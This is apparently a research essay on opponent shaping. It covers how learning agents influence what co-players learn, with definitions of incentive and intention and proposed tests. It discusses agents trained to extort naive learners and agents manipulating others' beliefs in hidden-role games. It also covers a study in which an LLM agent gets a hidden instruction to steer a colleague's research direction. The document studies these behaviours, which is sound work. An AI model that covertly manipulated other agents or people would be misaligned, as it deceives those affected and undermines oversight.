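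A lack of response does not rule out shaping either. Press and Dyson advise a player who wants to extort a simple learner to use a fixed policy, and to watch the co-player only if it might refuse. A player who follows this advice has chosen the policy for its effect on the co-player's learning, but would show no response in the frozen test. Balaguer and colleagues' training process also selects Good Shepherd's policy for its effect on learning.

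| | Not selected for its effect on learning | Selected for its effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy fixed during the trial** | A frozen naive learner | Good Shepherd, a deliberate extortioner |
| **Policy changes during the trial** | A naive learner | LOLA, M-FOS, SHAPER, M-MAML |

Tests of responsiveness can separate the rows of this table but not the columns, because a frozen naive learner and Good Shepherd could have identical action probabilities. To separate the columns, researchers need to know how the policy was chosen, or to repeat the training with co-players that can't learn and check whether it produces the same policy.

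## Intended shaping and incidental influence

Saying that an agent shaped its co-player can mean that the agent changed what the co-player learned, that training rewarded the agent for causing this change, or that the agent acted in order to cause it. Each can be true when the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The agent changed the co-player's learning | The co-player's learning trajectory beside the agent and beside a baseline partner |
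| Training rewarded the agent for changing it | The training objective, the co-players used in training, and the results of retraining the agent with co-players it can't influence |
| The agent acted in order to change it | The agent's update rule, and whether it gives up payoff that only the co-player's learning could repay |

Comparing trajectories establishes only the first claim, however well researchers choose the baseline. It shows how a co-player's learning differed between two partners, but not why either partner behaved as it did. For the other two claims, researchers need definitions of incentive and intention.

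### Incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study incentives. In these diagrams, arrows connect an agent's decisions to the things they affect and finally to the agent's utility. One example is an algorithm that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how often the user clicks. The designers want the algorithm to recommend posts that match the user's interests, without polarising the user to make clicks easier to predict.

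An agent has a response incentive for a variable if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive if it can influence its utility through that variable. The second incentive requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the decision through the variable to the utility, and the user's opinions lie on such a path.

In opponent shaping, the co-player's policy takes the place of the user's opinions. The agent's policy in episode *k* affects the co-player's next update, which affects the agent's return in the episode after that:

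θ₁(k) → θ₂(k+1) → V₁(k+1)

This path leads only to later returns. A naive learner's updates don't account for these returns, so it has no instrumental control incentive. M-FOS and SHAPER include later returns in training, so their training can create this incentive.

The two kinds of incentive also distinguish steering a co-player from adapting to it. An agent that predicts its opponent's moves in matching pennies has a response incentive for the opponent's policy, even if it cannot change that policy. The frozen co-player test detects responses, so an agent can pass it without any incentive to influence its co-player's learning.

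*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an older definition that counted any variable an agent would gain from manipulating, including variables it can't influence. Under that definition, almost every player in the prisoner's dilemma has an incentive to control the co-player's policy, even when the co-player can't learn. Requiring a causal path from the agent's decision to the variable excludes such cases.

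A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the payoffs may make the influence worthless. Designers can also remove the path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions "path-specific objectives", which reward an agent only for effects along chosen paths. To train an agent without rewarding shaping, researchers could calculate its return as if the co-player had followed the trajectory it would have followed with a naive partner. The agent would still be rewarded for playing well, but not for influencing what the co-player learned.

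### Definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To test this, they fix the outcome at the value the chosen action produced and compare that action with a set of alternatives. If an alternative is now at least as good, the outcome was part of the reason for the action. A further condition excludes outcomes that played no part in the choice.

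Ward and colleagues refine this definition and illustrate it with Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

The same reasoning works for a co-player's learning. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Θ₂(π) the learning trajectory that the co-player follows beside π. The agent chose π over π′ in order to change the co-player's learning if

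V₁(π′, Θ₂(π′)) < V₁(π, Θ₂(π)) ≤ V₁(π′, Θ₂(π))

The first inequality means that π earns more when the co-player learns from whichever policy the agent uses. The second means that this advantage disappears if the co-player will learn the same thing anyway.

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma wants the highest payoff per round after its co-player has finished learning. It chooses tit-for-tat over constant defection, and the co-player learns to cooperate unconditionally. Tit-for-tat then earns −1 per round, while constant defection would have taught the co-player to defect and earned −2. If the co-player had been certain to cooperate anyway, constant defection would have earned 0, and the agent would have had no reason to choose tit-for-tat. The agent therefore chose tit-for-tat in order to change what the co-player learned.

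The result depends on which alternatives researchers include. If the co-player learns tit-for-tat instead of unconditional cooperation, constant defection earns only −1.92 against tit-for-tat, and the second inequality fails. The inequality holds if the alternative is unconditional cooperation, which earns −1 against tit-for-tat but would have taught a naive learner to defect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives and suggest that a default action, such as doing nothing, is often suitable. For opponent shaping, a naive learner's policy is a reasonable default.

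The definition also separates intended effects from side effects. The PPO version of M-FOS taught a naive learner to cooperate, which benefited M-FOS and lowered the learner's payoff. If that payoff had been certain to fall anyway, M-FOS would have gained just as much by making the learner cooperate, so the harm was a side effect. But this conclusion requires a model with separate variables for the learner's cooperation and its loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same sensitivity in a version of the trolley problem, where a bystander diverts a runaway trolley toward one man so that hitting him stops it before it kills five others. The bystander intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends the death if one variable covers both.

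Intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The model can be wrong, so an agent may intend to influence a co-player but have no effect on it.

Researchers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if its behaviour changes when someone else guarantees that outcome. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level still ran to the end when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

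The behavioural definition can also give a misleading answer. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. An intervention meant to remove one reason for acting can easily affect other reasons too.

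The two definitions agree when an agent always finds the best policy after an intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strictly higher return. Most shapers are far from meeting these conditions. Suppose researchers record the sequence of policies that a naive learner follows while learning alongside a LOLA agent, then make a scripted co-player repeat that sequence whatever the LOLA agent does. The LOLA agent will make exactly the same updates as before, because its formula doesn't depend on whether the co-player actually responds. The behavioural definition would then imply that LOLA never intended to influence anyone, even though its update contains a term for influencing the co-player.

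The design or training process could adapt to a scripted co-player, rather than the finished agent. A designer who knew the co-player was scripted would set LOLA's look-ahead rate to zero. For SHAPER or M-FOS, training rerun with scripted co-players would find a different policy. The behavioural definition therefore suits the training process better than the finished agent.

### Incentives hidden from the learner

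A training process can reward influence even when its designers have tried to exclude it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender, for example, can improve its predictions by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. Similarly, an agent that changes its co-player also changes its own later experience, much of which depends on the co-player's behaviour.

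Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it is present but not revealed. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

They built two simple tests of whether a learning algorithm keeps an incentive hidden. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

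| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **It defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **It cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers gave the agent a discount factor of zero, so its updates depended only on the current reward. Such an agent should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

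Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's own update still did not account for future rewards, but learners that had cooperated in the previous round had higher rewards when population-based training compared them, so it copied them more often.

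The other test is a prediction task with two targets that each average zero. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying in the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable. Such a prediction raises the learner's expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but reduces its error later. Again, ordinary learners passed, but learners trained with population-based training often failed.

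Failure can also occur without an outer process. With Q-learning that also ignored future rewards, agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection among them. An agent that mostly cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it records a reward of about 0 for cooperating, compared with about −0.5 for defecting once it mostly defects. The algorithm credited the current move with a benefit that the previous move had produced. Limiting an objective to current rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will behave as if future rewards didn't matter.

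This matters for naive baselines as well as suspected shapers. Researchers who try several learning rates or starting policies and keep whichever earns the most over a whole trial are running a small outer process, and may unknowingly select a naive learner for its influence on its co-player.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a learner's investment in the future went to its successor. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma test to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. Context swapping didn't work well in their news recommendation simulation.

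### Applying the definitions to difficult cases

The clearest case of incidental influence is a naive learner that learns faster than its co-player. In the Tandem game, a naive learner that learns ten times as fast as its co-player gains 0.82 at the co-player's expense. Each of its updates follows the slope of its own current payoff, and it would make the same updates if the co-player's path were the same but fixed in advance. It therefore has a large influence on the co-player without any incentive or intention to influence it. If someone chose its learning rate because of this effect, that person would have intended the influence, but the learner still would not.

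A LOLA agent with a wrong model of its co-player is nearly the reverse. If the co-player never takes the learning step that LOLA assumes, LOLA adjusts its policy to encourage a change that can't happen. The definitions of intention apply even to a formula with one extra term, because they require only a model of the world, a utility and a choice among actions, and LOLA has a simple version of each. Relative to its model, LOLA acts to change the co-player's learning, and a trajectory comparison would correctly show that it has no effect.

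LOLA can also have a large effect that differs from the intended one. When two LOLA agents in Chicken crash in most rounds, each has changed its policy to make the other swerve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient, who then dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Similarly, the LOLA agents intended to influence each other's learning, but did not intend the crashes. Researchers who inferred the goal from the outcome would wrongly conclude that the agents were trying to crash.

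In the third case, an outer process selects an agent for its influence, although the agent's own update is naive. Examples are M-MAML, whose training chooses only its starting policy, and the cooperative learners in Krueger and colleagues' populations. The outer process maximises a return that depends on how the agent affects its co-player's learning, but the agent's own updates don't account for that effect. The agent therefore can't sensibly be said to act for the sake of the influence, even though training rewarded it.

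### DUOS and the evidence that it shapes

DUOS is harder to classify, because Lee and colleagues trained it to maximize return over a whole lifetime and then examined whether shaping had emerged. It consists of a learned update rule and a policy that the rule adjusts. After each match, a small network receives a record of the share of rounds spent in each of the game's five situations, along with how often the opponent chose each action there, DUOS's own policy and its average reward. The network also receives DUOS's payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. Its output determines how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. It has no access to the opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

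In training, each lifetime began with a random policy and lasted 100 matches. The opponent mix initially gave 40% of the weight to naive learners, 40% to copies of DUOS, and the rest to players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit the current rule. The objective contains no term for influence, but a naive learner's updates affect DUOS's later returns, so DUOS had an incentive to shape those updates. DUOS was trained on its own return, except that when two copies played each other, each got credit for the average of their two returns.

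Lee and colleagues describe two findings from the prisoner's dilemma as "consistent with opponent shaping". One is that a naive learner becomes cooperative because of how DUOS's policy changes over time. To show this, they took DUOS's policy from the end of each 50-match lifetime and used it from the first match against the same naive learner.

| | DUOS as it learned | DUOS's final policy from the start |
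|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner's cooperation, last match** | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| **DUOS's reward per round, last match** | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| **DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime** | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| **Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime** | 0.90 | 1.15 |

All five training seeds gave the same pattern. This is strong evidence that DUOS changed the co-player's learning and that DUOS's final policy could not have done so alone. The random start of each lifetime rules out a favourable starting policy, which is the method M-MAML uses. DUOS also can't simply have exploited existing cooperation, because the naive learner initially cooperated in only about half of the rounds.

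The researchers froze only DUOS's final policy, so another explanation remains possible. An earlier policy from the same lifetime, held fixed, might have taught the learner to cooperate, and DUOS might have passed through it on the way to exploitation. The researchers also didn't replay DUOS's changing policies to learners that started differently, which would have shown whether DUOS needed to respond to its co-player or only to follow a suitable schedule. They didn't train the same network on the current match alone either, so it is unclear how much the incentive to influence later matches contributed.

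The other finding is that DUOS cooperates with a copy of itself, even though it makes a naive learner cooperate and then exploits it. Two copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% at the end. This is weaker evidence of shaping, because training rewarded each copy for the pair's average return, and two agents with a shared objective don't need to shape each other to cooperate. Lee and colleagues also trained a version only against copies of itself, again on the average return. Starting from random policies, these copies reached full cooperation by the ninth or tenth match. DUOS must respond to its opponent's behaviour to treat copies and naive learners differently, but responsiveness can serve purposes other than shaping.

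In the Coin Game, DUOS had an incentive to shape its opponent but learned like an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues think this was probably because the rule could only rescale an ordinary learning step in this game. Without a more flexible rule, it is impossible to tell whether training would have revealed the incentive. An objective that rewards shaping therefore does not establish that the trained agent shapes.

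In the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence supports the claim that DUOS changed its co-player's learning, and the objective gave it an incentive to do so. Training probably selected DUOS's behaviour at least partly for that effect, but the published controls don't test this directly. They also provide little evidence about whether the trained DUOS acts in order to influence learning.

### Retraining with co-players that don't learn

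Researchers can directly test whether training rewarded influence by retraining the agent with co-players whose policies stay fixed throughout each trial, which makes influence on their learning impossible. They keep the network, the objective and the amount of training the same, then pair the original and retrained agents with the same new learners. If the two agents behave alike, the chance to influence learning wasn't necessary for the behaviour. If only the original makes its co-players cooperate, training with learning co-players was necessary for that effect.

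An agent can't steer fixed co-players, but it also has no reason to keep tracking them once it has identified their policies. A predictor trained to follow a changing opponent in matching pennies would therefore behave differently after retraining with fixed co-players, even if it had never gained from influencing anyone. A better version uses scripted co-players, which replay sequences of policies recorded from real learners. They change during a trial, but the agent can't affect how, so it can gain by tracking them but not by steering them. This version is also closer to Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, which holds the outcome at the value it actually had.

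For DUOS, researchers would have to script its copies as well as the naive learners, since the copies also learn. They should take the scripts from many different runs. If all the scripted co-players played something like tit-for-tat, the retrained agent would learn to cooperate for the rewards within each match, and it might behave like the original for an unrelated reason. Researchers also need to retrain the original several times with different seeds, because two runs of the same training can produce noticeably different agents.

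One objection is that retraining creates a different agent with different experiences, so its behaviour can't show why the old one acts as it does. This is a serious problem for claims about a particular agent's intentions, because an agent may keep a habit after the original reason for it has gone. It matters much less for claims about what training rewarded. If ten training runs with learning co-players produce agents that teach cooperation, and ten runs with scripted co-players don't, then the chance to influence learning explains the difference.

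Context swapping could reduce the difference in experience. The co-players would keep learning, but after every update each agent under test would move to a co-player that another tested agent had taught. An agent that gave up reward to teach cooperation would pass the benefit to the next agent paired with that co-player and gain no advantage over its rivals. The tested agents would still meet co-players at every stage of learning. Given the failures that Krueger and colleagues found, researchers should first check that swapping removes the incentive to shape in a simple game where they know the answer.

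### Payoff that only a learning co-player could repay

If an agent teaches its co-player for a later reward, it may accept a lower payoff now. Researchers can measure this sacrifice by comparing the agent's return with the best it could have earned against the co-player's current policy:

sacrifice = max over θ′ of V₁(θ′, θ₂) − V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The returns must cover a whole episode. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat player loses a point now but regains it in the next round, when the player cooperates in return without having learned anything. Episode returns already include such gains, so only a change in the co-player's policy could make up for a loss that remains.

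The Tandem game gives a simple example. Player 1 controls *x* and earns −(x + y)² + 2x. Suppose *y* never changes. Player 1's payoff then rises with *x* at the rate 2 − 2(x + y), so it does best when *x* + *y* = 1, and a naive learner settles there. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, LOLA adds the shaping term 0.4(x + y) and settles where

2 − 1.6(x + y) = 0, that is, x + y = 1.25

Writing *s* for the sum *x* + *y*, player 1's payoff is

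V₁ = 1 − 2y − (s − 1)²

LOLA therefore does (1.25 − 1)² = 0.0625 worse than the best response for as long as the game lasts. It keeps *x* too high in order to make the co-player lower *y*, but this co-player can't learn.

The loss depends on how strongly LOLA tries to shape. For a look-ahead rate η below one half, the sum settles at 1/(1 − 2η):

| Look-ahead rate | *x* + *y* | Loss against a frozen co-player |
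|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learner) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.444 |

The same behaviour benefits LOLA when its naive co-player does learn. Once the sum has settled at 10/9, LOLA's payoff at each step is about 0.012 lower than its best response at that moment would give, but it rises by about 0.044 with every step as the co-player keeps retreating. These increases accumulate and soon far exceed the loss.

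Mistakes are hard to tell apart from sacrifices, because any agent that hasn't finished learning earns less than it could. If both players start at zero, *y* stays at zero and the step size is 0.1, then after five steps a naive learner earns 0.107 less than the best payoff and LOLA earns 0.074 less. A researcher who stopped then would attribute the larger sacrifice to the naive learner, which isn't shaping. The naive learner's shortfall later shrinks to zero and LOLA's settles at 0.0625, so researchers have to wait until the agent has stopped changing. Even then, an agent with a limited network may fall short because it never finds its best response.

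If an agent gives up reward to shape its co-player, the sacrifice should also depend on whether the agent can benefit later. An agent that knows when a trial will end has no reason to shape its co-player in the last episode, because the co-player won't update in time for the agent to benefit. Agents trained with COALA-PG fit this pattern, since they encourage naive learners to cooperate and then exploit them towards the end. A sacrifice that disappears when the co-player can no longer learn, or when no later episodes remain, is hard to explain as a mistake. It is also hard to explain as kindness, because an agent that valued its co-player's reward for its own sake would have the same reason to help in the last episode as in the first.

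A sacrifice that persists against a frozen co-player is more ambiguous. LOLA keeps sacrificing because its formula doesn't change when the co-player stops learning, but an altruistic or badly trained agent might do the same. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity for LOLA by changing its look-ahead rate, but for agents without such a setting they would need to combine the freezing test with retraining.

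DUOS shows how difficult the measurement can be with only average scores. In the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. If it had cooperated at that rate whatever DUOS did, DUOS would have earned about 4.72 per round by always defecting, 0.33 more than it got. DUOS might have sacrificed that difference to keep the learner cooperative. But the learner might have cooperated less within the match if DUOS had always defected, in which case DUOS may have sacrificed nothing. Each player's policy has only five probabilities, so Lee and colleagues could calculate DUOS's best response exactly from the saved policies of each match.

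The test can also miss intended shaping, because an agent can sometimes influence its co-player without giving up any reward. Against a co-player that always defects, an agent can open with defection and then copy the co-player's last move. It earns −2 per round, the same as constant defection, because the co-player never cooperates and so the agent never does either. Yet the policy would reward any move towards cooperation, so a naive learner's gradient would point towards cooperating. In Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner already hunts stag more than half the time does best by hunting stag, which also encourages the partner to continue.

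The definition of intention allows for influence that loses no payoff, since its second inequality includes equality, but a test that looks for lost payoff can't detect such influence. Retraining can help when several policies have the same immediate payoff but differ in what co-players learn from them. Scripted co-players don't learn, so training with them doesn't favor the policy that leads learners to cooperate, and different runs should end with different choices among the tied policies. If runs with learning co-players consistently end with the policy that leads them to cooperate, its effect on their learning is probably the reason. Retraining would also fail to detect intention in the Stag Hunt example, because hunting stag is the better choice whether or not the partner can learn.

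## Testing AI agents whose learning rule is unknown

The game experiments depend on five conditions that are easy to arrange in a simulation. Researchers can reset the co-player to its starting policy, and they know how it learns. They can also replace the suspected shaper with a naive learner, run the experiment with many different seeds, and agree on what to measure. Experiments with agents built on large language models rarely meet all five conditions. Garcia Segura and colleagues came close with ShapeLLM because they trained a small model themselves and limited it to one-letter answers.

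### Where a language-model agent changes

A co-player in the matrix games changes only when its learning rule updates its policy. A language-model agent can change in three ways: further training alters its weights, it may save notes in a memory store and retrieve them later, and its context (the text it reads before responding) grows with every message. Because its context grows, the agent can behave differently by the end of a conversation even if its weights and memory have not changed.

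Resetting the agent means undoing all three kinds of change. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes language-model agents as inherently stateless. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing between conversations unless someone adds a memory, so an empty context is enough to reset it. But long tasks require agents to store, retrieve and update memories across sessions, as Omri, Gan and colleagues point out in *Agent Memory* (2026). Researchers then also have to restore the memory store and any shared files the agents can read. Some systems keep memories in numerical parameters, where nobody can simply read and delete them. One of these, *RPMem* (2026), answered questions about an event with 86.7% accuracy just afterwards and 86.5% after further sessions. What such an agent learned from one partner could therefore affect its behaviour long after they stopped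 interacting.

An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its memory. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers transplanted either accumulated memories or a written persona from one agent to another in a simulated society of fifty. Across twenty pairs, each kind of transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor, and memories moved it slightly further than personas. Behaviour can also depend on context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most recent models in a stock-trading simulation kept to their assigned goal under direct pressure. A test that used only direct pressure would therefore have missed that they often drifted when they continued from the context of a weaker agent that had drifted.

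Researchers can find out which channel carried a partner's influence by exchanging its contents between runs. Suppose a co-player has worked beside partner A in one run and partner B in another, and its weights have not changed. Let *m* be its saved memory, *c* its saved context, and P(m, c) how often it behaves in some way on a standard test. Then

effect through memory = P(m_A, c_B) − P(m_B, c_B)

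effect through context = P(m_B, c_A) − P(m_B, c_B)

These two effects need not add up to the total, because a memory may matter only if something in the context leads the agent to retrieve it. If the weights have changed too, there are eight combinations to test instead of four.

Weights are the hardest channel to control from outside, because the developer decides when they change. Khoriaty and Riché (2026) argue in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, a post they label speculative, that agents trained together could also affect which behaviour is rewarded in training by helping or hindering one another.

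It is also hard to find a naive stand-in for the suspected shaper, because a general language model has no setting like LOLA's look-ahead rate that would switch shaping off. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used scripted strategies as partners, so that every model faced the same behaviour and the partner's adaptation could not confound the comparison. This shows how a model responds to a given strategy, but not what it would have learned beside another agent that adapts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models do adapt in iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, adjusting rapidly when an opponent changed strategy partway through a game.

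A co-player may change without any influence from its partner. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how language-model agents drift from their goals, measured drift as deviation from a neutral baseline and found some tendency to drift in every agent it tested. Baseline runs therefore need to last as long as the runs with the suspected shaper. Otherwise, evaluators could attribute a change to the partner when it came from the length of the task.

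### Agents that learn within an episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiments on shaping through context. Meulemans and colleagues had argued that agents come to cooperate because they first learn to extort naive learners and then meet other extortioners. Weis and colleagues asked whether the naive learners could be replaced by agents that adapt within a single game without updating their weights.

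Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs raised by two points, so that mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection 0. Each agent was a small recurrent network that took the whole history of the game as input. It faced another learning agent in half of its training games and a fixed player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the other half. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

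The researchers trained agents in two ways. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The other was a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. It then simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value Q of each possible move, and chooses moves with probability

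π(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) · exp(β · Q(history, a))

where *p* is the network's prediction of its own next move and β controls how strongly the estimated values change it. The researchers retrained the network on all the games collected so far and repeated the process 30 times.

Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. In one ablation (an experiment that removes part of the set-up), the researchers told each agent who its partner was, including the exact probabilities of any fixed player. In a second, they removed the fixed players. Agents ended up defecting in both cases, which fits the explanation that cooperation depended on having to infer the partner's strategy. The second ablation gives slightly weaker evidence in PPI's case, because the researchers also replaced PPI's pretraining games with random moves.

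They then tested the mechanism in stages, first training a PPI agent only against fixed players. It learned to identify a new partner's strategy and move to the best reply within the game. This helps against a partner that will not change, but it also makes the agent give in quickly to an extortioner.

To confirm this, the researchers froze the adaptive agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, and the A2C extortioner, playing an A2C victim, earned about 1.25. With these payoffs, scoring 1.25 requires the partner to cooperate in at least 62.5% of rounds. The PPI score is below the 1.0 that mutual cooperation earns, so the extortion is visible only in how the two players divided the reward. The A2C extortioner's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suggest that it had found a complicated way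 to exploit its particular victim.

Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. PPI pairs became cooperative. A2C pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later returned to defection.

### A naive baseline for learning in context

In these experiments, one network can be both a naive learner and a shaper. Within a game, it adapts to its partner as a naive learner does between games. Its weight updates, however, reinforce behavior that exploits the same kind of adaptation in others. Calling an agent "naive" therefore requires specifying whether the term refers to its adaptation within a game or to its weight updates.

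In-context learning also undermines one of the controls suggested for SHAPER, which is to train an otherwise identical agent rewarded only for the current episode. This control relies on the co-player updating only between episodes, but an in-context learner changes during the episode. An agent trained on ordinary episode returns can therefore benefit from steering the learner, as the extortioners did without any meta-game or long training horizon.

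The nearest equivalent of a naive learner is the agent that Weis and colleagues trained only against fixed players. It adapts to its partner, but none of its training partners could learn, so training never rewarded it for changing what a partner learned. Training did reward it for influencing the next moves of partners such as tit-for-tat, which respond without learning. Two such agents playing each other would provide an in-context version of the co-trained naive baseline, and replacing one with an extortioner would show what the extortion training added. Outsiders usually don't know which partners a commercial language model trained with, so they can't assume it is naive in this sense.

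The frozen co-player test needs changing too, because a co-player with frozen weights can still learn in context. The victim's weights were already frozen when the new agent learned to extort it, so researchers who froze only the weights would wrongly conclude that nothing was left to shape. To stop in-context learning, they also have to control what the co-player reads, for example by showing it only the last round or the same prepared history every time.

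It can be hard to tell whether such an agent has learned something or only responded. A network with fixed weights is a single policy that takes the whole history as its input, much as tit-for-tat takes the last move. Researchers could give the agent two histories that differ early on but have the same ten most recent rounds. If it behaves differently after them, the earlier rounds have had a lasting effect. Researchers could then introduce a new partner to see whether the effect carries over. Contexts are easy to copy, so they could also save one partway through a game and run many continuations from there, half with the suspected shaper and half with a baseline partner.

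### Shaping what another agent believes

A change in a co-player's beliefs can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a shaper that targets those beliefs directly. It is designed for games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players.

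Each observer holds a belief *b*(z), the probability it assigns to the shaper having role *z*. When the shaper takes action *a*, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

new b(z) = π(a | z) · b(z) / Σ π(a | z′) · b(z′)

Here π(a | z) is the chance that a player with role *z* would take that action, and the sum runs over all the roles. Suppose a loyal player thinks there is a 50% chance that another player is a spy. If spies make a certain move 30% of the time and loyal players make it 60% of the time, seeing the move once lowers the suspicion to 33%, and seeing it again lowers it to 20%. If the other player had not made the move the first time, the suspicion would have risen to 64%. If spies were known to make the move as often as loyal players, the suspicion would stay at 50% either way.

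D-BOS simulates *k* of these updates and uses a learned value function to estimate how much reward the resulting beliefs will bring. It then adjusts the shaper's policy to increase that estimate. The task reward determines whether the agent reveals or hides its role. Sane and colleagues show that this has the same mathematical structure as LOLA, except that D-BOS differentiates through a change in the co-player's belief instead of its parameters.

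The shaper therefore needs to model how the co-player interprets what it sees, but not how the co-player's weights change. Errors in that model accumulate. If the shaper's estimate of each log-probability is off by at most ε, its estimate of the belief after *k* steps is off by at most 2kε, measured as the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 after one step and 1.0 after five, out of a maximum possible difference of 2. In the game Rescue-the-General, D-BOS won 20.5% of games when it looked three steps ahead but only 6.6% when it looked five steps ahead, compared with 10.1% for ordinary PPO. The three-step result had a standard error of 13.8 points, so its advantage over PPO could easily be due to chance.

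The Avalon result is stronger. With a separate model of what each observer saw, D-BOS won 55.7% of games, compared with 34.3% for PPO, and the difference is more than three times its standard error. But win rate doesn't measure how far the observers' beliefs moved. The researchers also trained the shaper and its opponents together, and they leave open whether the strategies would work on agents that are new to the shaper, as language-model agents usually are.

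Beliefs could still be a useful outcome to measure in such an agent. Evaluators could copy the co-player at the same point in matched runs and ask each copy to rate the likelihood of various explanations for its partner's behaviour. They should check the answers against later choices, since the belief inside D-BOS is only the shaper's estimate, and a language model's stated belief may not determine its behaviour.

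### An instruction to influence a colleague

In the settings above, the researchers had built or trained the shaper. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a design for testing agents whose training an evaluator cannot inspect. Its baseline is the same agent without the instruction to influence its partner.

In the peer research setting, two language-model agents work on how to train a strong model using a weaker model's imperfect labels, a problem in AI alignment. Each starts with an assigned research direction. They take turns for up to 16 sessions and share files, an evaluation tool and a forum, but they can't send each other messages. In the baseline runs, both pursue their directions in good faith. In the other runs, one agent also receives a hidden instruction to draw its colleague towards a different direction without inventing facts. A third model then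 reads the colleague's record and scores how far the colleague's research has moved, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a change of direction.

The instruction raised the share of runs with a change of direction by 21.36 percentage points above the baseline drift (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 23.2). The effect varied between pairings of models. It was statistically significant in 12 of 23 and exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with itself. Some pairings can therefore be very susceptible even when the pooled effect is modest.

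Smith and colleagues distinguish the effect of giving the instruction from the effect among runs in which the agent attempts to influence its partner. They report only the first for the research setting. Researchers assign the instruction, so runs with and without it should otherwise be alike on average. But agents decide whether to attempt influence, and their decision may depend on how easily the partner would have changed direction anyway.

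Suppose half of all colleagues get poor early results and 40% of these change direction without encouragement. The other half get good results and never change. The baseline rate is then 20%. Now suppose an instructed agent attempts influence only when its colleague's results are poor, and its attempts have no effect. Among runs with an attempt, 40% of colleagues change direction, 20 points above the baseline. The whole difference comes from selecting the runs in which a change was already likely. Comparing all the instructed runs with all the baseline runs gives the correct answer of zero.

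A standard correction divides the effect of the instruction by its effect on the rate of attempts:

effect of an attempt = (change in outcome rate) / (change in attempt rate)

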